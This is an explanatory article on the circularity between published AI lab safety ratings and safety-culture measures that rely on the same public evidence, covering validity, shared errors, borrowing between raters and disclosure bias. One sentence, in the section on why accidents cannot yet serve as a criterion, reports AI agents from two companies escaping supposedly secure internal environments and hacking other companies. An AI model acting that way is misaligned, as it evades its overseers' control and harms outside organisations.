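# Circularity between AI lab safety ratings and safety culture measures that share public evidence

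## What are safety ratings and culture measures, and why check one against the other?

A frontier AI company builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the standard examples, and Meta, xAI and a few developers in China and Europe are usually included. Much of these companies' safety work happens out of public view, but several outside bodies try to judge it. They publish safety ratings, which are grades or scores for a company's safety practices and are sometimes called scorecards or indexes. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, uses American school grades. Its July 2026 edition gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+, and gave Mistral, a French developer, an F.

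Safety culture is harder to see from outside. It means the shared habits and expectations that determine how people in an organisation notice, report and act on risks. The term comes from nuclear power. *The Development and Implementation of a Safety Culture Survey* (Worthington, Hu and colleagues, 2024) recounts that after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, an international advisory group found, among other things, a general lack of safety culture. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a proposal for managing the risks of advanced AI, uses the International Atomic Energy Agency's definition, under which a strong safety culture gives safety issues "the attention warranted by their significance".

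Other industries learned the importance of safety culture from disasters. Before the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors already knew that the rubber seals could fail. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, find the same pattern at Chernobyl, Bhopal and elsewhere, where people knew the hazards well beforehand but social, political and economic pressures kept the organisation from acting on them. This would have been hard to spot from NASA's written procedures. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) accordingly advises auditors of AI companies to examine whether the culture actively looks for hidden faults, and not only whether safety policies exist. *Affirmative safety* goes further, suggesting that regulators could require AI developers to reach a sufficiently high score on an independent culture assessment. The accuracy of such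 scores matters if people are going to act on them.

### Two ways of scoring a culture

A culture measure is any instrument that scores safety culture. The most familiar kind is the staff survey. Worthington and colleagues built one for the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, and gave it to a large division of the agency's employees. One of its 75 items is "Individuals can report safety issues without fear of negative consequences." Staff mark how much they agree, and the average of their answers becomes part of the score.

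Outside raters try to assess the same thing in a different way. The AI Safety Index has an indicator called "Reporting Culture & Whistleblowing Track Record", which also concerns whether employees can raise safety worries without fear of retaliation. The Future of Life Institute lists six kinds of evidence for it: documented whistleblowing cases, the company's use of non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements, statements and conduct by its leaders, third-party evidence on whether staff feel safe to speak, leaks, and departures linked to safety. Most of these are public signals, meaning facts about a company that outsiders can see, such as resignations, news reports, reputations and published policies.

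The index's description of best practice for this indicator includes an anonymised staff survey in which at least 70% agree with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear", which is almost the same as the aviation item. The raters would like this inside evidence, but when they don't have it, they use what they can see.

Some culture measures are also made from outside the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the "risk culture" and "speak-up culture" of 12 AI developers from their published safety frameworks, which describe how they intend to manage severe risks. On risk culture, 8 of the 12 scored 10% or lower. Anthropic scored 50% for a commitment to mandatory periodic training in information security. That score is based on a written policy, which may or may not match what people do when a deadline is close.

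### Validity, criterion and correlation

Validity is the degree to which a measure tracks what it is meant to measure. A measure can be consistent without being valid, like a bathroom scale that shows 70 kilos for everybody. To find out whether a new measure is valid, researchers usually compare it with one they already trust, called the criterion.

The comparison usually produces a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. If companies with better staff survey results consistently had better safety grades, the correlation would be close to 1. If the survey results were unrelated to the grades, it would be around 0. A correlation doesn't show why two sets of scores move together.

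*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes the standard procedure. The investigator gives the test, obtains "an independent criterion measure on the same subjects", and computes the correlation. Most of the difficulty in applying this procedure to AI companies comes from the requirement that the criterion measure be independent.

When the investigator collects the criterion at about the same time as the test score, the study concerns what Cronbach and Meehl call concurrent validity. For example, an employer might compare applicants' results on a new aptitude test with their current supervisors' opinions of them. When the criterion comes later, such as how well the same people perform two years into the job, the study concerns predictive validity. For AI companies, comparing a culture score with this summer's safety grades is a concurrent check, while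 comparing it with accidents over the following years would be a predictive one. The predictive check has an advantage because an accident that hasn't happened yet can't influence the person filling in the score sheet today, whereas a supervisor's opinion or a published grade can.

### Why accidents cannot yet serve as the criterion

Transport researchers can compare safety culture measures with accidents. Sherry's *Further Validation of Safety Culture Measurement Tool for Improving Safety* surveyed a large regional railroad twice. The odds of reporting an accident were nearly five times greater among respondents who thought the organisation put productivity before safety. One would hope to find such a link, but the same respondents seem to have supplied both the opinion and the accident report, and someone who has just been through an accident may think less of their employer because of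 it. Worthington and colleagues recommend checking survey results against several other sources, including audit findings and records of accidents, incidents and injuries. They could not validate their own survey statistically, because each employee answered only a random subset of the questions.

The usual criterion is therefore imperfect even where it is available, and for frontier AI it is barely available. No AI company has had a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and a criterion on which every company scores zero cannot correlate with other scores because it does not vary.

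Waiting a few years would probably not help much. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful company runs a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and a careless one runs 2%. Over five years, the careful company has about a 95% chance of a clean record and the careless one about 90%. Their records would most likely look identical, even though the careless company is twice as dangerous. If all nine companies in the AI Safety Index ran the 1% risk, the chance of no catastrophe at any of them in five years would be about 64%. If one did occur, researchers would have only one event from which to rank nine companies.

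Smaller incidents are more common. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, report that AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. These events are serious, but a raw count of them could easily put the companies in the wrong order, because there are few of them, they differ in kind, and a company that looks harder for incidents and discloses them will have a longer list than one that does neither.

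That leaves the existing safety ratings, which are appealing because they cover the right companies and come as numbers. A panel of seven outside experts assigned the grades in the AI Safety Index. A researcher with a new culture measure can look up the grades in an afternoon, compute a correlation, and claim that the measure has been validated if the correlation is high.

Cronbach and Meehl point out that when a test is checked against a criterion, the criterion is sometimes no more valid than the test. In their example, a psychologist wants to know whether patients who count the dots in a figure during a drawing test are compulsively rigid, and uses a psychiatrist's rating of rigidity as the criterion. When questioned, the psychiatrist turns out to have been influenced by a patient who leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening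 blotters. If several such tests agree with the psychiatrist, Cronbach and Meehl write, we can conclude only that the tests and the psychiatrist assess some common factor. If a safety rating and a culture measure agree, that common factor might be safety culture, but it might also be press coverage.

### The circularity argument

The worry can be set out in steps:

1. Safety ratings draw much of their evidence from public signals.
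2. Many culture measures draw on the same public signals.
3. When a shared signal misleads, it pushes both scores in the same direction, so shared errors produce agreement.
4. A correlation that comes from shared errors looks just like a correlation that comes from two measures tracking the real culture.
5. Therefore agreement between a safety rating and a culture measure does not, on its own, establish that either is valid.

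Steps 1 and 2 are factual claims that hold more for some instruments than for others. The Future of Life Institute states that its evaluation relies primarily on public information. Its index also grades companies' published safety frameworks, and one of its indicators for those frameworks covers safety-oriented culture. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* bases its culture scores on the same type of document. A well-written framework can therefore raise a company's score on both, however the company operates in practice. A confidential staff survey is less affected because its answers come from people who work at the company. The argument applies to such a survey only to the extent that staff form their view of the company from the same headlines as everyone else.

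Step 3 has a long history in psychology. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, recall a 1920 finding by the psychologist Edward Thorndike that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at .63 with ratings of their voice quality. Thorndike thought this correlation was unreasonably high. The likelier explanation was a halo effect, in which a rater who had formed a good general impression of a teacher marked that teacher up on everything. A company's reputation could likewise raise both its safety grade and its culture score, even when different people produce them.

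Suppose two reviewers praise a new restaurant without having eaten there, both relying on the same glowing newspaper article. Someone who reads both reviews feels doubly sure of a good dinner, but has counted one source twice. If the article overpraised the restaurant because its author was a friend of the chef, both reviews repeat the mistake, and comparing them won't reveal it.

Now suppose the reviewers did eat at the restaurant, but after reading the article. Their agreement is worth something, though less than that of two diners who had never heard of the place. Campbell and Fiske treat independence as a matter of degree. They put agreement between very similar methods at one end of a scale and call it reliability (roughly, consistency). They put agreement between methods as different as possible at the other end and call it validity. Two scores that outsiders compile from the same news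 reports and policy documents are uncomfortably close to the reliability end.

One might argue that safety ratings could serve as a rough first criterion until a better one develops from them, since science often starts with a poor measure and does fine. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of temperature. The first criterion for a thermometer was the human sense of hot and cold, which is very fallible. The thermometer roughly agreed with that sense, then turned out to behave more regularly (samples of the same material melt at nearly the same reading), and eventually replaced it.

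Culture measures could perhaps start from safety ratings, as thermometers started from the sense of touch, but many lack an advantage that thermometers had. A thermometer's reading doesn't depend on what people say about the temperature. Its errors and those of human skin had different causes, so when the two agreed, heat was the obvious explanation. Thermometers also passed tests that didn't involve touch, such as giving consistent readings at melting points. A culture measure that starts from the ratings would need a similarly independent test, and comparing it with another score compiled from the same news reports would not provide one.

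The ratings and the culture measures may still be accurate, since public signals can be good evidence. Suppose several safety researchers resign from a company because managers keep ignoring their warnings. The resignations make the news, and the company's safety grade and culture score both drop, as they should. Now suppose the same number of researchers leave because a competitor offered them more money, but the press reports it as a revolt over safety. Both scores drop by the same amount as before, this time wrongly. Someone who has only the two scores can't tell which of these happened.

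## Where do the main safety ratings get their evidence?

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is a sensible place to start, because its evidence is easier to trace than most raters' and it borrows from other rating projects. The institute publishes the index's evidence file as an appendix, followed by the companies' answers to its survey, so readers can see where each piece of evidence came from.

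### How the AI Safety Index arrives at a grade

The Summer 2026 edition has 37 indicators, each a collection of facts about the companies. One covers whether a company rewards outsiders for finding safety flaws in its models, and another covers whether it marks AI-generated output so that people can detect it. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). Existential safety here means preparing for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities.

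The institute chose nine companies by consulting Arena, a public ranking of AI models, and considering which companies were still investing in frontier systems. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but the institute kept it in for one more edition.

Staff at the institute then gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026. Most of it is material the companies published about themselves, such as technical documents released with new models, research papers, policies, blog posts, and interviews or testimony by their leaders. The staff added news reports, assessments by outside research groups, and results on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of how models behave. When they had both company documents and reports about the company, they preferred the documents. They used investigative journalism for practices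 that companies had not disclosed.

The institute also emailed the companies a 35-question survey in April. Sixteen questions concern whistleblowing policies, and the rest cover topics such as outside testing before release and the use of new models inside the company. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. The survey can bring in facts that outsiders would otherwise miss. For example, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy, but other companies can describe their internal policies in their answers. The answers are still the companies' own accounts, and because the institute publishes them in full, anyone building a culture measure can copy them.

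On June 3 the institute sent the whole file to its seven reviewers, who were mostly professors of machine learning and specialists in AI governance. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise, using written standards to give every company a letter grade in each one. For example, a company gets a C for current harms if it has occasional moderate failures but keeps serious harms mostly under control. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

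Reviewers could weigh the indicators within a domain however they liked. One reviewer might base a governance grade mainly on a news story about retaliation, and another mainly on the company's legal structure. Outsiders can look up what the reviewers read but can't work out how much a particular news story contributed to a grade.

| Company | Score | Grade | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
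| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

(OpenAI's grade is a C in the institute's scorecard and a C+ in the accompanying text. The C is probably right, because a C+ starts at 2.3 and the scorecard seems to round down.)

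The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. If answering were unrelated to the scores, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. The margin was narrow, though, with Z.ai in fifth place only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud. Perhaps companies that care about safety are more willing to answer. Answering may also raise a company's grade, since it gives the reviewers more to credit and taking part is one of the ten information-sharing indicators. xAI skipped the survey for the first time and fell from fourth place to seventh, but the published grades don't show how much of that fall, if any, came from the missing answers.

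In early December 2026, the Future of Life Institute's home page still listed the summer edition as its latest. The previous winter edition came out in December 2025, so a new one may come out soon.

### What the index borrows

The institute openly uses other people's work, most of all that of SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. SaferAI developed the indicators that the index uses for companies' safety frameworks, and it gave the institute the evidence behind its own assessment of those frameworks. The institute's reviewers do all the scoring.

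An earlier edition seems to have borrowed more. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (July 2025) listed percentage scores for five companies on each criterion, most likely taken from SaferAI. Under decision-making, xAI scored 75% for naming a person responsible for each major risk, 0% for a management risk committee, 10% for rules on whether to go ahead with a model and 75% for procedures to escalate incidents. These average 40%, close to Anthropic's 44%. A reviewer who saw such scores before grading would have found them hard to ignore. The November 2025 sheet of the same name listed the frameworks' contents next to the matching requirements of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers.

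Grading the contents afresh is an improvement, but it doesn't make the two ratings independent. SaferAI's criteria still determine what the reviewers look for. If SaferAI's staff misread or overlooked a passage, the mistake could pass into the institute's file and then into seven people's grades.

SaferAI's own rating is the study of 12 developers' published frameworks mentioned earlier for its low risk-culture scores. It applies 65 weighted criteria from established risk management to each developer, producing 780 scores, and SaferAI published its reasoning and supporting quotations for each score. The study uses only the frameworks because legislation has started to refer to them, which makes it useful to know what they commit companies to do. This means every company is judged on the same type of evidence, but a company gets no credit for good practices that its framework omits and isn't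 penalized for breaking the commitments in it.

The index takes some of its evidence on existential safety from AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman that evaluates how AI companies work to avert catastrophic risks. AI Lab Watch tracks the technical safety research that companies publish. It was last updated in September 2025, almost nine months before the institute stopped collecting evidence, so the institute's staff added later research. They also covered the companies that the tracker had left out. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that helps people inside AI companies raise concerns, supported the institute's research on the quality of whistleblowing policies.

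Four of the nine current-harms indicators come from outside benchmarks: two by Stanford University, one called TrustLLM, and a set curated by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. A company can't raise its score on these by writing a better policy, which is unusual among the evidence reviewers use. But the four benchmarks would make up only about 7% of the overall grade if reviewers weighted all nine indicators in the domain equally.

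Some of the other outside evidence is less independent than it sounds. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (December 2025) complained that external safety reviews were far from independent. The summer 2026 survey therefore asked companies about their financial and governance ties to the evaluators they used. Some developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said they offered to pay outside testers. Paid testers can still do honest work, but the company has usually had a say in who tests its model and what they may publish.

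The index also reuses much of its December 2025 edition. Thirty-five of the 37 current indicators come from that edition, the panel is largely the same with one new member, and the scorecard prints each company's previous grade under the new one. This makes it easier to follow a company over time, but two similar grades in a row are weak confirmation of each other because largely the same panel used nearly the same indicators to assess many of the same documents.

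### When people who read the same file agree

Raters often check their work by having two people score the same material. One study did this for the voluntary safety commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. The researchers gave each of 16 companies 30 scores for how well its public disclosures showed that it was keeping its commitments. The two people scoring agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores and disagreed on about 117.

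Some of that agreement would have occurred by chance. If every score were a yes or no and both coders had tossed coins, they would have agreed about half the time. By that standard, 75.6% is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. This is a respectable result for a difficult task, and it suggests the scoring rules were clear enough for the coders to apply them in broadly similar ways.

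Two coders can agree on a score and both be wrong. Suppose a company claims on its website that a specialist team tests every model before release, but the team tests only one model in three. Both coders would award the point. Better training or stricter scoring rules would not help, because the coders read the page correctly. Someone would have to compare the page with other evidence, such as the team's test records.

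The same applies to the institute's seven reviewers, who all worked from one file. Averaging their grades removes only some of the error. Suppose a typical reviewer is off by half a grade point because of personal quirks, and by another half point because the file is misleading. If these errors are unrelated, a single reviewer will typically be off by about 0.71 points (the square root of 0.5² + 0.5²). Averaging seven reviewers shrinks the personal part to about 0.19, but it doesn't shrink the error from the file, which pushes all their grades in the same direction. The panel is therefore still off by about 0.53. With seventy reviewers the figure would be 0.50. Adding reviewers who use the same file can't reduce the error below half a point, but adding one with different evidence could reduce it a lot.

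The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so nobody outside can calculate how closely the seven reviewers agreed. Their published comments show at least one disagreement, over governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that there were no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. A lack of reports can mean that nothing bad happened or that nobody heard about it, and the reviewers couldn't tell which from the file.

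Reviewers can also agree because they think alike. Axios (2026), in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, pointed out that several panel members are prominent researchers and advocates who share significant concerns about advanced AI. The institute chose its reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but it accepts that their backgrounds shape their judgements. Their concerns may well be justified, but if seven people who worry about AI catastrophe all mark down Mistral, whose leaders play down that risk, their agreement is less surprising than it would be from a panel with mixed views.

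### When a company says nothing

The institute lists reliance on public information as one of the index's main limitations. Companies control what they disclose, so a low grade can reflect poor safety work or just poor communication. The institute also can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which is a big assumption about companies that know they are being graded. It adds that focusing on observable practices may undervalue factors that are hard to measure, such as safety culture. This matters for anyone who hopes to use the index as a criterion for a culture measure.

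One of the commitments in the White House study was to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, from theft. Companies averaged 17% on this commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero, including Apple, Nvidia and Palantir. Palantir sells software to armies and intelligence agencies, so it probably has defences against theft but sees no reason to describe them publicly, where thieves could read about them. If so, the zeros reflect how little these companies disclosed and are weak evidence about their security.

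The institute handled the same lack of disclosure differently. It leaves spending on the security of model weights out of the index, because companies rarely disclose it, and looks at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. This avoids the misleading zeros, but it means the index omits an important safety practice.

Publishing habits may also explain which companies scored highest in the White House study. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon had the six highest scores, at least 60% each, and they are also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They might be more careful than the other ten companies or better at producing the kind of documents that raters look for, and the scores fit both explanations.

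Reviewers for the AI Safety Index had so little evidence about some companies that they relied partly on context, such as national regulation. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have no published safety framework, so the file listed general commitments they had signed, which one reviewer dismissed as generic. The institute acknowledges that the ratings of the three Chinese companies largely reflect China's regulatory environment. National law applies to all three companies regardless of how careful they are, so it can't help much in telling them apart.

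*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) is designed to measure openness, and scores developers on what they disclose about their models. It covers 13 companies and 100 indicators, and the team publishes transparency reports for the companies alongside the scores, according to the project's website (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). This edition, from December 2025, is the latest, and it added indicators on how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor that use.

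The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the drop may come from changes to the indicators, as Stanford University (2025) acknowledged. The 2025 edition was the first to update the original indicators, and the team made several of them more demanding. To guard against a conflict of interest, Bommasani independently reviewed the contributions of Kevin Klyman, a team member who took a job at Google in October 2025, after the scores were final.

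A low transparency score is good evidence that a company is secretive, but it isn't evidence that the company is careless, since a company can run excellent tests without disclosing them. Safety ratings that rely on disclosure mix secrecy with carelessness, so they would probably correlate with the transparency index even if secretive companies were just as safe as open ones.

### Ratings with less documentation

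Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, assessed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in April 2026. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) briefly reports that the four companies followed the recommended practices to varying degrees, and that the assessors called for stronger documentation and controls, for example in managing models after release. eWeek did not report what evidence the assessors read. They may well have read public documents again, in which case agreement between their results and the AI Safety Index on these four companies would add little.

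The 2026 assessment probably used Berkeley's own guidance, the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025). The Berkeley team introduced an earlier version in Tech Policy Press' *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems* as a set of practices for identifying, analysing and reducing risks. They tried that version out on four models of the time: GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. If the assessment did use this guidance, its criteria differ from SaferAI's, but ratings based on the same documents would still reflect any errors in them.

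Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, also co-authored an older review of AI companies' safety policies. In October 2023 the British government published 42 recommended safety practices, and six leading AI companies released their safety policies the same day at the government's request. *AI Safety Policies*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, compared the policies with the recommendations and concluded that the companies fell short. There is no sign that either project copied the other's scores, but both draw on Stein-Perlman's knowledge and outlook, and perhaps share some of the same blind spots.

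### Which ratings borrow and which merely overlap

The table below separates documented borrowing from overlap. A rating borrows when it takes criteria, evidence or results from another project. Two ratings overlap when they use the same kind of source or involve the same people. Both can spread errors in the source, but borrowing can also spread the first rater's own mistakes, such as a misread sentence or an overlooked document.

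| Rating | Evidence it uses | Documented borrowing | Overlap only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 (Future of Life Institute) | Company documents, news reports, outside assessments, company survey, benchmarks | Indicators and evidence from SaferAI; research tracking from AI Lab Watch; outside benchmark results; support from the AI Whistleblower Initiative | Uses company disclosures, as the White House study and the transparency index do |
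| SaferAI's framework study | Published safety frameworks | None found from other ratings; supplies the AI Safety Index | Companies' published policies, also central to the 2023 policy review |
| AI Lab Watch | Companies' published safety research, among other things | None found from other ratings; supplies the AI Safety Index | Shares Stein-Perlman with the 2023 policy review |
| White House commitments study | Companies' public disclosures | None found | Uses company disclosures, as the AI Safety Index and the transparency index do |
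| UC Berkeley assessment, April 2026 | Not reported by eWeek | Probably uses Berkeley's own guidance; none found from other ratings | Covers four companies that are also in the AI Safety Index; shared evidence likely but unconfirmed |
| Transparency index, 2025 (Xiong and colleagues) | Companies' disclosures about their models | None found | Uses company disclosures, as the AI Safety Index and the White House study do |
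| 2023 policy review (Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues) | Safety policies that six companies released | Recommended practices from the British government; none found from other ratings | Shares Stein-Perlman with AI Lab Watch |

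## What do culture measures draw on, and where do they overlap with ratings?

Researchers can score a company's safety culture by asking its staff or by judging the company from outside. Aviation and railway researchers have long asked staff, but no published and validated staff survey seems to exist for frontier AI companies. The nearest equivalent comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), the non-profit that supported the AI Safety Index's research on whistleblowing policies. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a page urging companies to publish those policies, draws on interviews and an anonymous survey of AI company insiders. Many interviewees did not know or understand their employer's system for reporting concerns. However, AIWI published a few quotations and no scores for individual companies, so researchers cannot use its survey to rank them.

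The remaining culture measures are scores made by people outside the companies. Two of them cover several companies and are published with their evidence: the "Reporting Culture & Whistleblowing Track Record" indicator in the AI Safety Index, and the culture criterion in SaferAI's study of published safety frameworks. Both are also parts of safety ratings. The indicator is one of four in the index's governance domain. SaferAI's culture criterion makes up 10% of its governance score, which makes up a quarter of its overall score. Most ready-made culture measures that could be compared with the ratings are therefore already part of them.

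### What the Reporting Culture indicator cites

The Future of Life Institute designed this indicator to measure how companies behave rather than what their policies say. Under its instructions, evidence from the last 24 months counts twice as much as older evidence. The table lists the evidence available to its reviewers in summer 2026.

| Company | Evidence in the company's entry |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements (2024); endorsed SB 53, a Californian AI law that protects whistleblowers; no known retaliation cases since the summer 2025 edition |
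| OpenAI | Dismissed an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature, citing sexual discrimination (2026); safety-driven resignations and disputes over exit contracts (2024) |
| Google DeepMind | An AI engineer's claim of unfair dismissal after protesting against military work, which Google disputes; retaliation claims by a Google sales employee and a former Google Cloud director; older conflicts with staff who raised ethical or scientific objections |
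| Meta | Legal action to stop a former policy director promoting her memoir; older confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses that a US labour regulator ruled illegal |
| xAI | A leak about a project that asked more than 200 employees to record their faces to train the company's chatbot |
| Alibaba Cloud | Dismissal in 2021 of an employee who had publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault |
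| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral | No public or media record of incidents, disputes or leaks |

None of the nine entries contains any third-party evidence on whether staff feel safe to speak, although that is one of the indicator's six types of evidence. Resignations over safety appear only under OpenAI. Most of the other material concerns harassment, privacy or a memoir. This material is somewhat relevant, because a company that punishes someone for reporting harassment may well punish someone for reporting a dangerous model. But it is weak evidence of whether an engineer can tell a manager that a model isn't ready for release.

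Another problem is that two of the claims in Google DeepMind's entry come from people who worked elsewhere in Google. One sold advertising or other services in Britain, and the other was a director in the cloud business. The entry notes that a judge dismissed all of the sales employee's claims. Such cases arguably belong in the entry, because Google's code of conduct also covers its AI staff and the parent company probably decides how to handle a tribunal claim. But a reviewer skimming the table sees many disputes listed for Google DeepMind and few for Anthropic, which has no sales force on Google's scale to bring such claims.

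Size alone could produce much of that difference. Suppose that every year, at every company regardless of culture, one employee in 50,000 brings a complaint that makes the news. A company with 200,000 employees would average four such stories a year, while a company with 2,000 would average one every 25 years.

Anthropic's entry, by contrast, lists only a promise about contracts, support for a law, and the absence of known incidents. The first two are creditable public positions, but they are closer to written policy than to the demonstrated behaviour that the indicator is supposed to capture.

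### How SaferAI scores culture from wording

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for SaferAI, averages three scores for culture: whether leaders set a strong tone on risk, whether awareness of risk is part of daily work, and whether staff can speak up. Anthropic scored highest of the 12 developers at 63%, followed by xAI at 58%. OpenAI scored 15%, Google DeepMind 12% and Meta 3%.

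xAI's high score may surprise anyone who remembers that the AI Safety Index gave it an F for governance. The researchers gave xAI 50% for tone because its framework acknowledges serious dangers from AI. It got another 50% for risk culture, because it said it might survey employees on how they expect AI to develop. A promise to protect whistleblowers earned 75%. All of this is in the document, so the scores follow from the scoring rules. But as Stelling and colleagues themselves point out, xAI released its Grok 4 model without the usual document of test results, although its framework had committed it to sharing them.

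OpenAI's low score also depends heavily on which document the researchers read. They marked it down on speaking up because its framework mentions a whistleblowing policy without promising that the company won't retaliate. (The study's text gives OpenAI 25% on this point, but its results table gives 10%. The higher figure would raise the culture score from 15% to 20%.) The whistleblowing policy itself, a separate document, does rule out retaliation, and the Future of Life Institute gave it 10 out of 10 for its anti-retaliation provisions.

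### Departures

Departures are among the better public signals of an AI company's safety culture, because people who leave know things that outsiders don't, and a researcher who gives up a very well-paid job over safety is probably serious about it. But outsiders usually learn why someone left from that person, who may not be free to talk.

Many technology companies use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid former staff to criticise the company. Bullock and Arnold (2025) note in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that these are often broad enough to appear to cover genuine whistleblowing. A court might refuse to enforce one against a whistleblower, but the threat of a lawsuit can still keep people quiet.

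Non-disparagement agreements can reverse the ranking of two companies' safety cultures. Suppose six researchers leave each company in a year because managers ignored their safety concerns. The first company lets them speak freely, and three go public. The second makes them all sign non-disparagement agreements, and only one goes public. Outsiders count three protest resignations at the first company and one at the second, and conclude that the second has the better culture.

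Meta's dispute with Sarah Wynn-Williams, its former director of global public policy, shows how strict such terms can be. An arbitrator barred her from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes her appearing on stage in London and theatrically sealing her lips whenever the conversation approached the subject of Facebook. Outsiders know about this case because she had already written a book, but a rater would find nothing from someone who signed the same agreement and stayed silent.

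In its safety framework, Anthropic commits not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns or disclosing that such a clause exists. If it keeps that commitment, outsiders could at least find out whether former staff are under contract to keep quiet, which would be useful to know about every company.

A count of departures also has to be compared with the size of the safety team. A company with 200 safety researchers will lose more of them than a company with five, even if it treats them better, and a company with no safety team can't have any resignations from it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so a lack of protest resignations there wouldn't be evidence of a good safety culture.

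### Press reports

Journalists find things that companies would prefer to hide, and raters have no real substitute for their reporting. A press report about an internal dispute may also be a sign that the company's own channels for raising concerns have failed. A reporter who has worked extensively with whistleblowers writes in Transformer that nearly all of them tried an official channel before they went to the media.

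A lack of press reports is much harder to interpret, as the index's reviewers found with DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Mistral is French and the other two are Chinese, so they probably get less attention from the English-language press than OpenAI does. That is a more likely explanation for the lack of reports than their having fewer disputes.

The index's notes on best practice count a low number of leaks in a company's favour, on the theory that a healthy company deals with issues internally. But a company whose employees are frightened would also have few leaks.

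Reporters also hear about and cover dramatic events, such as dismissals and lawsuits, more than ordinary ones, such as being left out of meetings. One insider in AIWI's anonymous survey expected using the official channel to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". If companies usually punish dissent in subtle ways, a rating that relies on news reports will miss most of it.

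Sometimes the press reports a relevant event, but raters can't mark any company down for it because the company isn't named. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company had sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for better whistleblowing systems. He declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

### Reputation

Reputation isn't one of the index's six types of evidence for reporting culture, but it can still influence the scorers. Some of it is informative. AI safety is a small field where people change jobs often, and a researcher who has heard the same complaint from five former colleagues has learned something that no document contains. But a general impression of a company also affects judgements it is irrelevant to, as it did with the ratings of teachers' voices in Thorndike's study.

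The index's own evidence file condenses older events into general judgements about a company. OpenAI's entry for summer 2026 includes a recap of the winter 2025 edition, which itself recaps the summer 2025 edition. The entry reduces the events of 2024 to one sentence, which describes an internal culture "marked by safety-driven resignations and public disputes". Google's older cases are likewise reduced to a sentence about a record of repeated conflicts. These summaries may be fair, but a reviewer who reads only them sees an earlier judgement of the company and can't assess the events independently.

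A bad reputation can also lower a company's score more than a single news story can. If reviewers weighted every indicator in the governance domain equally, Reporting Culture would make up a quarter of the governance grade and about 4% of the overall grade. If a retaliation story lowered a company's grade on this indicator by a full point, its overall score would fall by only about 0.04. But a reviewer who thought the company was reckless might also mark it down on risk assessment, information sharing and everything else.

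### Published policies

Employees can use a written policy to learn where to report a concern and what protection to expect, and they can cite it if the company breaks its word. The policy may also have legal force. Under SB 53, California can fine a large AI developer up to $1 million for violating its own safety framework. A company with no policy is probably worse on average than one with a detailed policy.

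The main distortion arises because companies know who will read what they publish. Stelling and colleagues suggested improvements alongside their scores to show companies exactly where they fell short. These suggestions help a company that wants to manage risk better, but they are equally helpful to one that only wants a better score, which can add the recommended sentence and change nothing else. The researchers acknowledge that public assessment may encourage strong commitments "made primarily for reputational benefit".

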